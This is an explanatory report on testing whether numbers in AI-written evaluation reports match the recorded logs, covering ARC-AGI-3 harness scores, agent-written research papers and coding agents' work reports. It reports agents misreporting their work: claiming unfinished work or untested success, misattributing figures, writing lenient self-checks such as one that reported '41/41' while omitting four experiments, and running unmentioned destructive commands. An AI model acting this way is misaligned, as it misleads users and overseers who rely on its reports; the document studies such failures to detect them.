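# Testing whether model-written numbers about evaluations match the recorded results

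## What a number about an evaluation claims, and what it means for the record to support it

To evaluate an AI model, someone runs it on a set of tasks, scores its outputs and saves the scores to files. A benchmark is a set of tasks that many people reuse to compare models. Most readers never open the files and only see a number in an announcement, a news article or a research paper. Language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) increasingly write the text around that number. Whether the number matches the files is a narrower question than whether the model is good, but it is still hard to answer.

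A *numerical claim* is a statement that gives a number or date for a stated quantity, such as a model's score on a named benchmark under a named scoring rule. The *record* is the set of logs, result files and tables that the evaluation produced. Some researchers now require the two to agree. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents (models that run code and carry out long tasks on their own) to write follow-ups to scientific papers, and told them in advance that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the execution logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check that included this rule.

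### The parts of a claim

Take the sentence "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3". GPT-6 Astra is a model that OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation behind the benchmark, ARC Prize, tested Astra and published its results on launch day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* opens with two scores, and in full they come to this:

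| Part of the claim | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Model and setting | GPT-6 Astra, "max" reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, "high" reasoning effort |
| Benchmark and version | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set |
| Metric | Relative human action efficiency | Relative human action efficiency |
| Harness | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| Sample size | 55 games | 55 games |
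| Date | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Unit | Percent | Percent |
| Value | 62.7 | 99.9 |

A harness is the software that determines which tools a model can use and what information carries over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries over the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

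*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how much a harness's settings can change a score, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn, and could see less and less of what it had already tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping messages, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

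The two Astra scores also differ in reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. People who quote the pair as "the effect of the harness" overlook this. With effort held at "max", the two harnesses' scores in ARC Prize's table are 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of 35.9 points. At "high", they are 54.8% and 99.9%, a gap of 45.1 points. The 37.2-point gap between the headline scores reflects changes in both harness and effort.

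The metric is easy to misread as well. A score of 62.7% does not mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines it, the score for a level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the number taken by the middle-ranked human who finished the level, with a cap a little above human efficiency. Later levels weigh more than earlier ones within a game, and the total is the plain average over games. A model that finished every level of every game in twice the human number of actions would score 25%, although it had solved everything. At ten times the human number it would score 1%.

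"ARC-AGI-3" is the name of three collections: 25 public games, 55 Semi-Private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The public games are easier by design. Academic groups have access only to these, which is why *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that learns the rules of unknown environments, reports on the 25 public games and their 183 levels. Two papers can each accurately report a "score on ARC-AGI-3" and have no game in common. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports both a competition score of 16.53 on a hidden set, which gives later levels more weight, and unweighted efficiency percentages on the public games. The paper explains the difference in a caption, which a language model may well leave out of a summary.

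Sample size matters in two ways. With 55 games, one game failed outright costs 1.8 points, so a score of 99.9% leaves no room for a failed game. The count can also differ between the things under comparison. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 and claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings. ARC Prize handles gaps another way: the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* state that tasks a model did not complete count as incorrect. Either policy is defensible, but they can produce different averages from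 the same work. (The launch also means that "Astra", without a version number, now fits more than one model.)

A claim about an evaluation result can fail to match the record because of its units or its date. A rise from 62.7% to 99.9% is an increase of 37 percentage points, or 59%, so calling it a "37%" increase is wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* relays a finding by Fortune, which compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post. In those copies, Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, was 4.2%, then 2% by 5:20 that afternoon, and later 4.2% again. Whether a quoted rate matches the post therefore depends on when the post was read.

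### What counts as the record

Checking a reported number requires deciding which files count as evidence. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked each number in the *Into the Unknown* submissions and accepted as evidence only the result files, tables of values and logs that programs write when an experiment runs. They excluded the agent's code, its notes and the paper itself, because an agent's mention of a number is not evidence that an experiment produced it. During development, they noticed that their checking program was indexing the finished text of the agents' papers as evidence, so the program could confirm a number by finding it in the claim being checked, and they excluded those files.

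The public record for Astra is mostly a table in a blog post. ARC Prize has sometimes released more. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two earlier models, with the reasoning beside each action, and ARC Prize made its analysis package public. But the replays linked beside the scores come from the public games, while the scores, 0.43% and 0.18%, come from the Semi-Private set, so a reader can watch the models play but cannot recompute their scores.

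A *supported claim* is one whose value the record gives for the very quantity the claim describes, allowing for rounding. When OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, the recorded 0.43% supported it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues turn "allowing for rounding" into an exact rule. If the claim states a value $v$ to $d$ decimal places and the record holds $u$, the two match when

$$|u - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$$

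give or take a tiny allowance for computer arithmetic. A percentage may also match a recorded fraction, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804. By this rule "63%" is a fair report of 62.7% and "62%" is not. The rule covers only the value, however, and says nothing of the other parts in the table above.

### Three questions about one number

Checking a number about an evaluation means asking whether the number is in the record, whether the record gives it for the quantity claimed, and whether the recorded result is sound. Passing one check does not mean the number passes the next.

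TNW noticed that François Chollet of ARC Prize gave Astra's Standard-harness score in a post as 66%. No cell in the published table is 66% or rounds to it, so against that table it is an *untraced number*, a value found nowhere in the available record. This doesn't show that Chollet made it up. ARC Prize's own post thanks him for reviewing it early, so he may have had an unfinished run in mind, or he may have misremembered. Alfaqeeh and colleagues label such values "not found" and do not treat them as fabricated, because a value that someone computed but never saved is just as absent from the files as one that someone invented. Some missing numbers can be checked by calculating them from recorded values. TNW writes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness "by 34 points". The table doesn't contain 34, but it does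 contain the two scores, 96.7% and 62.7%, which differ by 34 points.

A *misattributed number* appears in the record, but for a different experiment, metric, model or run than the one the claim describes, so searching the record for the value won't catch the error. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, one agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the files give 0.99920 as the result of the baseline run that the method was meant to improve on. Another agent reported that a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files is a time in seconds. Someone citing ARC Prize's post would make the same error by writing that Astra "scored 96%", because the post gives 96.0% as the share of levels on which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline.

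"GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" doesn't specify a harness or effort level, and twelve cells of ARC Prize's table fit that description, with scores from 17.5% to 99.9%. The claim is incomplete rather than misattributed, because the value is recorded and nothing in the sentence contradicts the cell it came from. The harm comes when a reader or later writer fills in the missing part, which happened immediately. As TNW recounts, the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, about an eightfold rise, whereas the mismatched scores suggest nearly thirteenfold. The error is hard to spot partly because the correct comparison also shows a very large improvement.

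A sensible working rule is that a claim may omit a detail only if changing that detail would not change the value much. By that rule, a claim about the Astra test can omit the date but not the harness. The programmer Simon Willison included the harness in a single sentence on his weblog, giving the 99.9% with its harness's name and $19,000 cost, followed by the default harness's 62.7% for $26,000.

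A number can match the recorded result even if the evaluation is a poor measure of what it is meant to test. To show why it never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves. The sentence "this harness scores 100% on the public set of ARC-AGI-3" is true and complete, and any log of the run would support it. But the score is worthless as a measure of a model's ability to learn an unfamiliar game, because the harness learns nothing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise warn that when their checking program certifies a number, the number has a recorded result behind it, but the experiment that produced the result may still be flawed. Sound tests can also be reported misleadingly, as ARC Prize's tests of Astra were when newspapers set 99.9% beside 7.8%.

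### Finding out by changing a number

Comparing a finished report with the record can show that a number is right, but not how the model got it. A model that writes "62.7%" may have read ARC Prize's table, or it may be repeating an article it saw in training, in which case it would write "62.7%" even if the table gave a different number. Similarly, a report without errors can't show whether a checker (the program, model or person that decides whether the record supports a claim) catches mistakes, because a checker that approves everything would be right about every claim in it. Researchers therefore change a number on purpose and see how the model or checker responds.

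A *source swap* tests whether the writer depends on the record. The tester replaces a value in the record with another of the same kind, such as 62.7% with 57.2%, and has the model write its report again. A *claim swap* tests whether the checker detects a wrong value. The tester leaves the record unchanged and changes 62.7% to 57.2% in the finished claim. A *citation swap* tests whether the checker detects a wrong referent. The tester keeps the number but moves its citation to another place in the source that has the same number. For example, ARC Prize's table has 98.4% twice in the Provider Adapter column, once at "medium" effort and once at "xhigh", and a checker that looks only for the number will accept either row for a claim about the "medium" run.

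## How often model-written reports misstate recorded results

A swap test is informative only if the planted errors resemble the ones models make. Planting values that occur nowhere in the record works if models mostly invent numbers, but it misses the main problem if they mostly copy real numbers into the wrong sentence. The earlier evidence didn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. In MLR-Bench (2025), Chen, Xiong and colleagues had AI agents do open-ended machine-learning research. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That phrase seems to cover both results that nobody computed and results from experiments that went wrong, and comparing a paper with its logs would catch only the first kind.

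### Papers that contradict their own files

*Into the Unknown* gives a more detailed count. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. For each follow-up, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and submitted a paper, code and logs. GPT-6 Astra then checked these files against an integrity rubric, a problem-specific list of questions about whether the paper can be trusted. It graded each paper four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed in at least three gradings.

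The headline figure of 114 failures in 135 needs some care, because a paper fails if it fails a single item. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count 2,376 graded integrity items, or 17.6 per paper. Suppose an agent satisfied each item nine times in ten, independently. The share of its papers that failed would be

$$1 - 0.9^{17.6} \approx 0.84$$

which happens to be the share that did fail. (The agents really failed about 20% of items, and the weaker agents account for most of those failures.) So the figure is compatible with papers that are mostly accurate.

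More to the point here, Lee and colleagues found that 85 of the papers, or 63%, reported at least one number that contradicted the recorded evidence. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. A paper can fall into several of these groups. Only two presented a hard-coded result, meaning a value typed into the program, as if the program had computed it. The agents differ enormously:

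| Agent (15 papers each) | Numbers contradict evidence | False claims of completed work | Fail the integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 12 | 15 |

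The count ranges from 0 to 14 papers out of 15, so an average rate for "AI agents" isn't very useful. Even Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, from the same company, differ by nine papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no link between run length and failing the integrity check after adjusting for which agent did the work and on which problem. Before that adjustment, papers that passed came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours against 9.2 for those that failed. Slow agents reported results badly even on their short runs.

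A better clue is how often agents checked their own work leniently, which Lee and colleagues found in 58 of the 64 runs whose full histories they read. In one run they describe, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a completion check that took its list from that same program. The check reported "41/41" runs complete, which was correct for that list, but the list omitted the four experiments.

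### Where the unsupported numbers come from

Knowing that a paper failed doesn't tell a tester where its wrong numbers came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to 18 of the papers and labelled 256 numbers by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the passage around it, next to the three entries in the agent's result files that matched it best, and could open other files as well. There were four possible labels:

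- *Traceable* (158 numbers): the record supports the claim.
- *Wrong source* (47): the number is misattributed.
- *Not found* (6): the number is untraced.
- *Not a claim* (45): the number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or the extraction program made a mistake.

That leaves 211 real claims, of which 53 lacked support, and 47 of those 53 (89%) were misattributed numbers.

It would be wrong to conclude that a quarter of the numbers in these papers are unsupported. The sample deliberately included many claims that an automatic checker had already certified, so it contains too many good ones. To correct for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave each labelled claim the weight

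$$w = \frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of eligible claims of its kind (certified or not) in its paper and $n$ is the number of those that they sampled. If a paper had 100 uncertified numbers and they sampled ten, each of the ten would stand for ten. After this correction, misattributed numbers make up 81% of the unsupported ones.

They sort the misattributed numbers into recurring patterns, including these:

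| Pattern | What the paper reports | What the files hold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | 0.0453 is a standard deviation, from a different run |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean error over three seeds | The value for one seed, or an absolute error where the paper gives a relative one |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | 0.1437 is the mean error of a different arm of the experiment |
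| Setting, not result | A result of 0.1000 | 0.1000 is a training setting |

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds. In two further patterns, the reported number comes from the wrong model or from an unrelated line. The fidelity of 0.9992 is an example of the first, because it belonged to the baseline, and the circuit "growth" of 1.57 is an example of the second, because it was a time in seconds.

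A claim swap that replaces 62.7% with a random percentage imitates the rarer error. To imitate the more common one, the replacement has to be another value from the same record, preferably from a neighbouring row, or the standard deviation printed beside the mean. A checker could catch every random replacement and still be nearly useless on papers like these.

Of the six numbers that the annotators couldn't find, some are quoted from earlier literature, some look like values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved, and a few have no candidate source. None of this proves that an agent invented a number.

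The labels also leave out whole numbers, because most of those are counts, indices or years. Some of the clearest errors noted in the Astra judge's written comments are in whole numbers. For example, one paper reports 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) where the logs show 320, and another reports ten seeds where the agent ran nine. So the 81% describes measured results with decimals, and the split for counts could be quite different.

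How far can the labels themselves be trusted? Two annotators labelled 48 of the numbers independently and agreed on 45. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected from how often each annotator uses each label. Here $p_e$ works out at a little over 0.4, and $\kappa$ at 0.89, which is high. It is 0.75 if one uses the first annotator's original labels. That annotator changed four of them after a review, done with an AI assistant, found that they broke the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the new label in all four cases, which is reassuring.

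The other 208 numbers have only the first annotator's label, and both annotators belong to the research team. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the old labels, 15 labels stayed the same. The other five all changed to "wrong source", so the published labels, if anything, undercount misattribution.

### A second judge passes twice as many papers

The figures of 85 and 114 come from the verdicts of one model, GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote the papers with the best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same prompt, rubric and grading code. Opus passed 12 of them on integrity, while Astra had passed 6. The two models agreed on 22 papers. Opus passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed.

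Part of the gap may be noise. Lee and colleagues had both judges grade 52 papers four times each. Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times on 86.5% of the papers, while Opus 5.5 did so on only 69.2%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had the budget for only one Opus grading on 26 of their 30 papers. But noise should push verdicts in both directions, and a seven-to-one split is lopsided. Opus 5.5 also failed individual items less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average, which is more than chance would readily explain.

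It was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic's models, by 8.6 points, compared with 2.2 for OpenAI's and 3.8 for the open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download). With 30 papers, a gap that size between groups could easily be due to chance. But both judges found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, and the automatic checker, which uses no language model, certified a much larger share of their numbers than of anyone else's. So Astra's lead probably isn't due only to a judge favouring its own work.

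Nobody has established which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to review some of the papers and compared their criticisms with the rubric verdicts, but they asked about research direction, weaknesses and scientific quality, not integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't settle the 438 items on which their two judges disagreed. The ranking of the vendors is more reliable than any pass rate, and "63% of papers contain a contradicted number" should always be followed by "according to GPT-6 Astra". The hand labels come from the same 135 papers, so they don't provide a second benchmark.

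### Work reports from coding agents

A much more common kind of report is the message a coding agent leaves when it finishes a task. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied these messages in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They sampled 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One author labeled the claims in each report by comparing them with the commands and outputs that came before it, and another verified the labels. They call a claim unfaithful if it concerns the agent's own work and the records contradict it or don't support it.

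Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained more than one. Claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records did not count against a report, so the true share may be higher. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the share may be different for company code.

To find out what the errors look like, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sort these into four categories, and a claim can belong to more than one:

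- *Overstated task success* (69.3%): the agent announces that something is complete or works, and the records don't establish it.
- *Misreported observations* (13.3%): the agent gets a measurement, an action or the outcome of a check wrong.
- *Faulty technical explanations* (12.4%): the agent presents a guess about a cause as fact, or states a false rule about how a tool behaves.
- *Misattributed evidence* (8.3%): the agent credits real information or work to the wrong source, object or version.

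Wrong quantities account for 11 of the 339 claims. Coding agents may get numbers wrong more often than this suggests, because the collection contains only errors that a user noticed, and a wrong count is easy to overlook.

In one case where the user did notice, an agent had created four new to-do files and reported "Pending todos: 6 → 14". The directory held ten files, the original six and the four new ones. The agent may have added the four twice, which would give 14, but this is a guess. When the user asked how the total had jumped, the agent listed the directory again and corrected the count in its status file. Recounting the files was the reliable check, since small whole numbers are so common that searching the record for "14" might not have helped.

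The category of misattributed evidence is the most similar to the misattributed numbers in the research papers. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but its output listed an older version of the code, and the new version hadn't started. A checker that looked only for a healthy result would have accepted the report.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to detect such claims. It takes a report and the record of the preceding work, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each with the record, guided by the four categories. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 labelled claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports, withholding the labels and anything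 that happened after the report.

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its alarms that were right (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Share of unfaithful claims it flagged (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. The averaging matters because the published rates imply that only about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, so a detector that labeled every claim faithful would be about 80% accurate.

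When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, a very strong model missed 40% of them even though it had the evidence. The structured version, which used categories and went claim by claim, missed 13%. The comparison doesn't show how much each of those two changes contributed to the improvement. It also treats the annotators' labels as correct, and some are debatable. In one report, the agent claimed that an installation command had created a certain file. The record showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the command had succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while FaithDetector flagged it.

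### Claims that the tests passed

"All tests pass" is perhaps the most common claim a coding agent makes about an evaluation, and the 2026 studies don't clearly establish how often it is false. Parikh (2026) made the most direct attempt in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. He gave coding agents small software projects and compared each agent's final message with the log of the commands it had run. He tested 14 configurations (each a model and the software that runs it) 18 times each, and counted the runs in which the agent claimed that the tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI did one of these in five runs, Claude Code did in two, and most configurations never did.

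That count pools three behaviours, so Gemini CLI's rate of false test claims is at most five in 18. Most configurations had a count of zero, so inventing a test run outright seems uncommon, at least on small tasks.

Overstating what a real check showed is more common in the cases that Yang and colleagues collected. They attributed 21 of their 339 admitted claims to a misreported check outcome. In one, an agent ran a program that looks for formatting errors and filtered the output to leave only a summary line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run on 236 files but not whether it had found problems, and a later run did find one. In another 56 claims, an agent treated a real step or partial check as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin's startup against a stand-in for the real program, saw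 it finish in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it wouldn't hang, but it hung on the next try.

A claim about tests can also be true but misleading. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive programming requests taken from real projects, and graded every request with hidden tests. The agents submitted work as complete once their own tests passed. Depending on the model, 66% to 84% of the requests also passed the hidden tests, and the rest contained mistakes that the agent had missed. When models had to judge whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time, little better than chance. These results don't show that any agent lied about its tests. A checker that compares "all my tests pass" with the log would often correctly accept the claim even though the software was broken.

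### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage per question. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

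The rejections had little to do with dishonesty. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no evidence that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the results didn't hold up. In one run, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's headline claim. In the other, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, which would have made a more exciting paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agents also supplied a script to reproduce every result.

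Both agents abandoned their best ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called it a huge leap to go from a few unsuccessful signals to "there are no signals." In a paper that reports a negative result like this, the conclusion may be far too strong even if all the numbers are correct.

By contrast, the same model wrote 15 papers in *Into the Unknown*, and 12 of them contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, according to the Astra judge. Several differences between the settings might explain this. Kirgis and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 in different software and had it send drafts out for repeated AI review. The script may also have helped. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values directly from result files, instead of retyping them, would remove most misattribution, but they haven't tested this. The study by Kirgis and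 colleagues also covered only two papers and five runs in all, so it could have missed a problem that varies between tasks.

The two findings can also both be true. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception to make a better story, but an agent that reports a disappointing result in good faith can still give a standard deviation in place of the mean.

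## Changing a number in the source and having the report written again

A source swap means changing a recorded value and having the report written again. If a claim in the report depends on that value, the claim should change too. If it stays the same, the number came from somewhere else.

The method comes from research on question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, replaced the answer throughout the passage, and asked the questions again. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany". In *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) require a model to change its answer to match a relevant text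 when that text conflicts with what the model learned in training. This requirement is much harder to dispute for a report on an evaluation, where the writer's job is to report what the files contain, than for world history, where the text may be wrong.

### One swap from start to finish

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 500 programming tasks. The record is a log with one line per task and a summary file with the totals. A tester gives both files to a language model, asks for a short report, and gets this sentence:

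> Model A passed 357 of 500 tasks (71.4%), ahead of model B with 341 (68.2%).

The tester checks this first report against the record and keeps only the numbers that the model got right. Longpre and colleagues do the same with answers. If the model had already written 375 in the first report, finding 375 in the second would not show whether the model keeps repeating recorded values after the source changes. However, the follow rate then excludes the numbers that the model first got wrong. If a model reports 80 of 100 numbers correctly and then follows 76 of the 80 swaps, its follow rate is 95%, but it got only 76 of the original 100 numbers right at both stages. A tester should therefore publish how many numbers the first check removed.

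The replacement should be a *same-type value*, meaning one of the same kind, unit, format and plausible range as the original. Here the tester changes 357 to 331, a whole number below 500 that appears nowhere else in the record. This change also puts A behind B, so a model that updates the number but still reports A as ahead will contradict itself. Changing 357 to 349 (69.8%) would leave A ahead. Both kinds of swap are worth running, since a model may update a score when its conclusion still holds but not when the new score overturns it.

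The tester then has to change everything that someone could calculate from the old count:

| Entry in the record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks A passed | 357 | 331 |
| Tasks A failed | 143 | 169 |
| A's pass rate | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| Standard error of A's pass rate | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| A's lead over B | 3.2 points | −2.0 points |
| Mean pass rate of A and B | 69.8% | 67.2% |
| Higher-scoring model | A | B |

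The standard error measures how much a pass rate $p$ would vary from one sample of $n$ tasks to another, and for independent tasks it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

so even this entry shifts a little. In the log, 26 lines have to change from pass to fail. If the summary also breaks the results down by difficulty, those counts must add up to 331 as well, and it would look odd if all 26 new failures fell among the easiest tasks.

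The same version of the model should then write the report again in a fresh session, with the same instruction and settings. It must not have access to its first report, its notes or a chart drawn from the old data. If any of these still contains the old value, 71.4%, a model that repeats it may just be copying what it read.

The tester also needs to confirm that the changed file reached the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in robot controllers that turn images and instructions into movements, has this problem when it replaces the contents of a robot's memory between two attempts at a task. In one experiment it can give only a lower bound on how much of the swap was delivered, a coverage of 0.70 to 0.83, so it limits its estimates to "the swap as delivered". If an agent chooses its own files, the tester can check the command log to see whether it opened the summary.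 If it never did, the 357 in the new report is still bad reporting, but the model didn't read 331 and write 357 anyway.

### What the second report can look like

There are five possible outcomes for a swapped number:

| Outcome | Example of the second report |
|---|---|
| New value | "Model B passed 341 of 500 tasks (68.2%), ahead of model A with 331 (66.2%)." |
| Old value | "Model A passed 357 of 500 tasks (71.4%), ahead of model B with 341 (68.2%)." |
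| Third value | "Model A passed 313 of 500 tasks (62.6%)." |
| Omission | "Model B came out ahead." |
| Flagged inconsistency | "The summary lists 331 passes for model A, but the pass rate beside it implies 357." |

A third value may be a miscopied number or a number recorded for something else, and it helps to count these separately. The 313 above is nowhere in the record and looks like a miscopied 331. If the model had instead reported 341 passes for A, it would have given A the number recorded for B.

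Omissions are ambiguous because a short report may leave out A's score for reasons unrelated to the swap. A sentence like "Model B came out ahead" shows that the model used the new data, even though it doesn't give A's score. A flagged inconsistency shouldn't occur if the tester has changed everything that depends on the count. When one does, the tester should look for a leftover old value before attributing the error to the model.

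Real reports will often mix new and old results. A model might write "Model A leads with 66.2%, against 68.2% for model B", which has the new percentage but the old ranking, or "331 of 500 (71.4%)", which has the new count but the old percentage. A scorer that only searched for the new percentage would pass the first sentence, and one that only searched for the new count would pass the second. The count, the percentage and the ranking are different claims, so each needs its own score.

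Differences in formatting can also cause scoring errors. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match between the model's answer and the expected one. They then read 40 answers that had matched neither the original nor the replacement after a same-type swap. Three were the original answer in another form, and five were the replacement in another form, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", so a fifth of the 40 were in the wrong group. For numbers, the scorer has to treat 0.662, 66.2% and 66% as the same result, but not 67%.

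If the tester changes the count but forgets the rate, the summary will give A 331 passes out of 500 and a pass rate of 71.4%, which can't both be right. A model that reports "71.4%" has copied the record accurately, but the scorer will count it as keeping the old value. One that writes "331 of 500 (66.2%)" has recalculated the rate without saying so, and one that writes "331 of 500 (71.4%)" has copied both numbers without comparing them. The best report points out the conflict. A tester may want to run this version on purpose to see whether a model detects contradictions, but the results should be counted separately from those of a complete swap.

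### Follow rate and persistence rate

Let $N$ be the number of valid swaps, $n_{\text{new}}$ the number after which the report gives the new value, and $n_{\text{old}}$ the number after which it gives the old one. The *follow rate* $F$ and the *persistence rate* $P$ are

$$F = \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{N}, \qquad P = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{N}$$

The rates needn't add up to 1, because $N$ also includes omissions, flags and values that match neither the original number nor the changed one. A model may persist with the original number because it remembers a published score or because it expects a more familiar one, and the persistence rate doesn't show which.

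Longpre and colleagues summarise their results with a single number instead, the memorization ratio. In the notation used here it is

$$M_R = \frac{P}{P + F}$$

The memorization ratio is convenient, but it ignores cases where the writer omits the number. For example, suppose two writers each face 60 swaps. The first gives the new value 54 times, gives the old value 3 times, and omits the number 3 times. The second gives the new value 18 times, gives the old value once, and omits the number 41 times. Both have a memorization ratio of 5.3%, but their follow rates are 90% and 30%, so the first is much more useful to a reader who needs the numbers.

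### Choosing a believable replacement

Longpre and colleagues sort answers into people, dates, numbers, organisations and locations, and replace them in four ways. Corpus substitution uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset. Type-swap substitution uses an answer of a different type, such as replacing Saint Peter with "42", to see how a model handles nonsense. Popularity substitution chooses a replacement based on how many people read its Wikipedia page, and alias substitution uses another name for the same thing.

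Corpus substitution suits evaluation results because scores from other records make realistic replacements. But "number" is too broad a category for choosing them. In one of the passages from Longpre and colleagues, the number of farmers in the United States was replaced with "1000 sq metres", which is numeric but isn't a number of people. The model answered 757,900, the passage's figure for agricultural workers, so the swap led to a misattribution instead of testing whether the model would follow a new number. A replacement for a pass count should therefore come from other pass counts.

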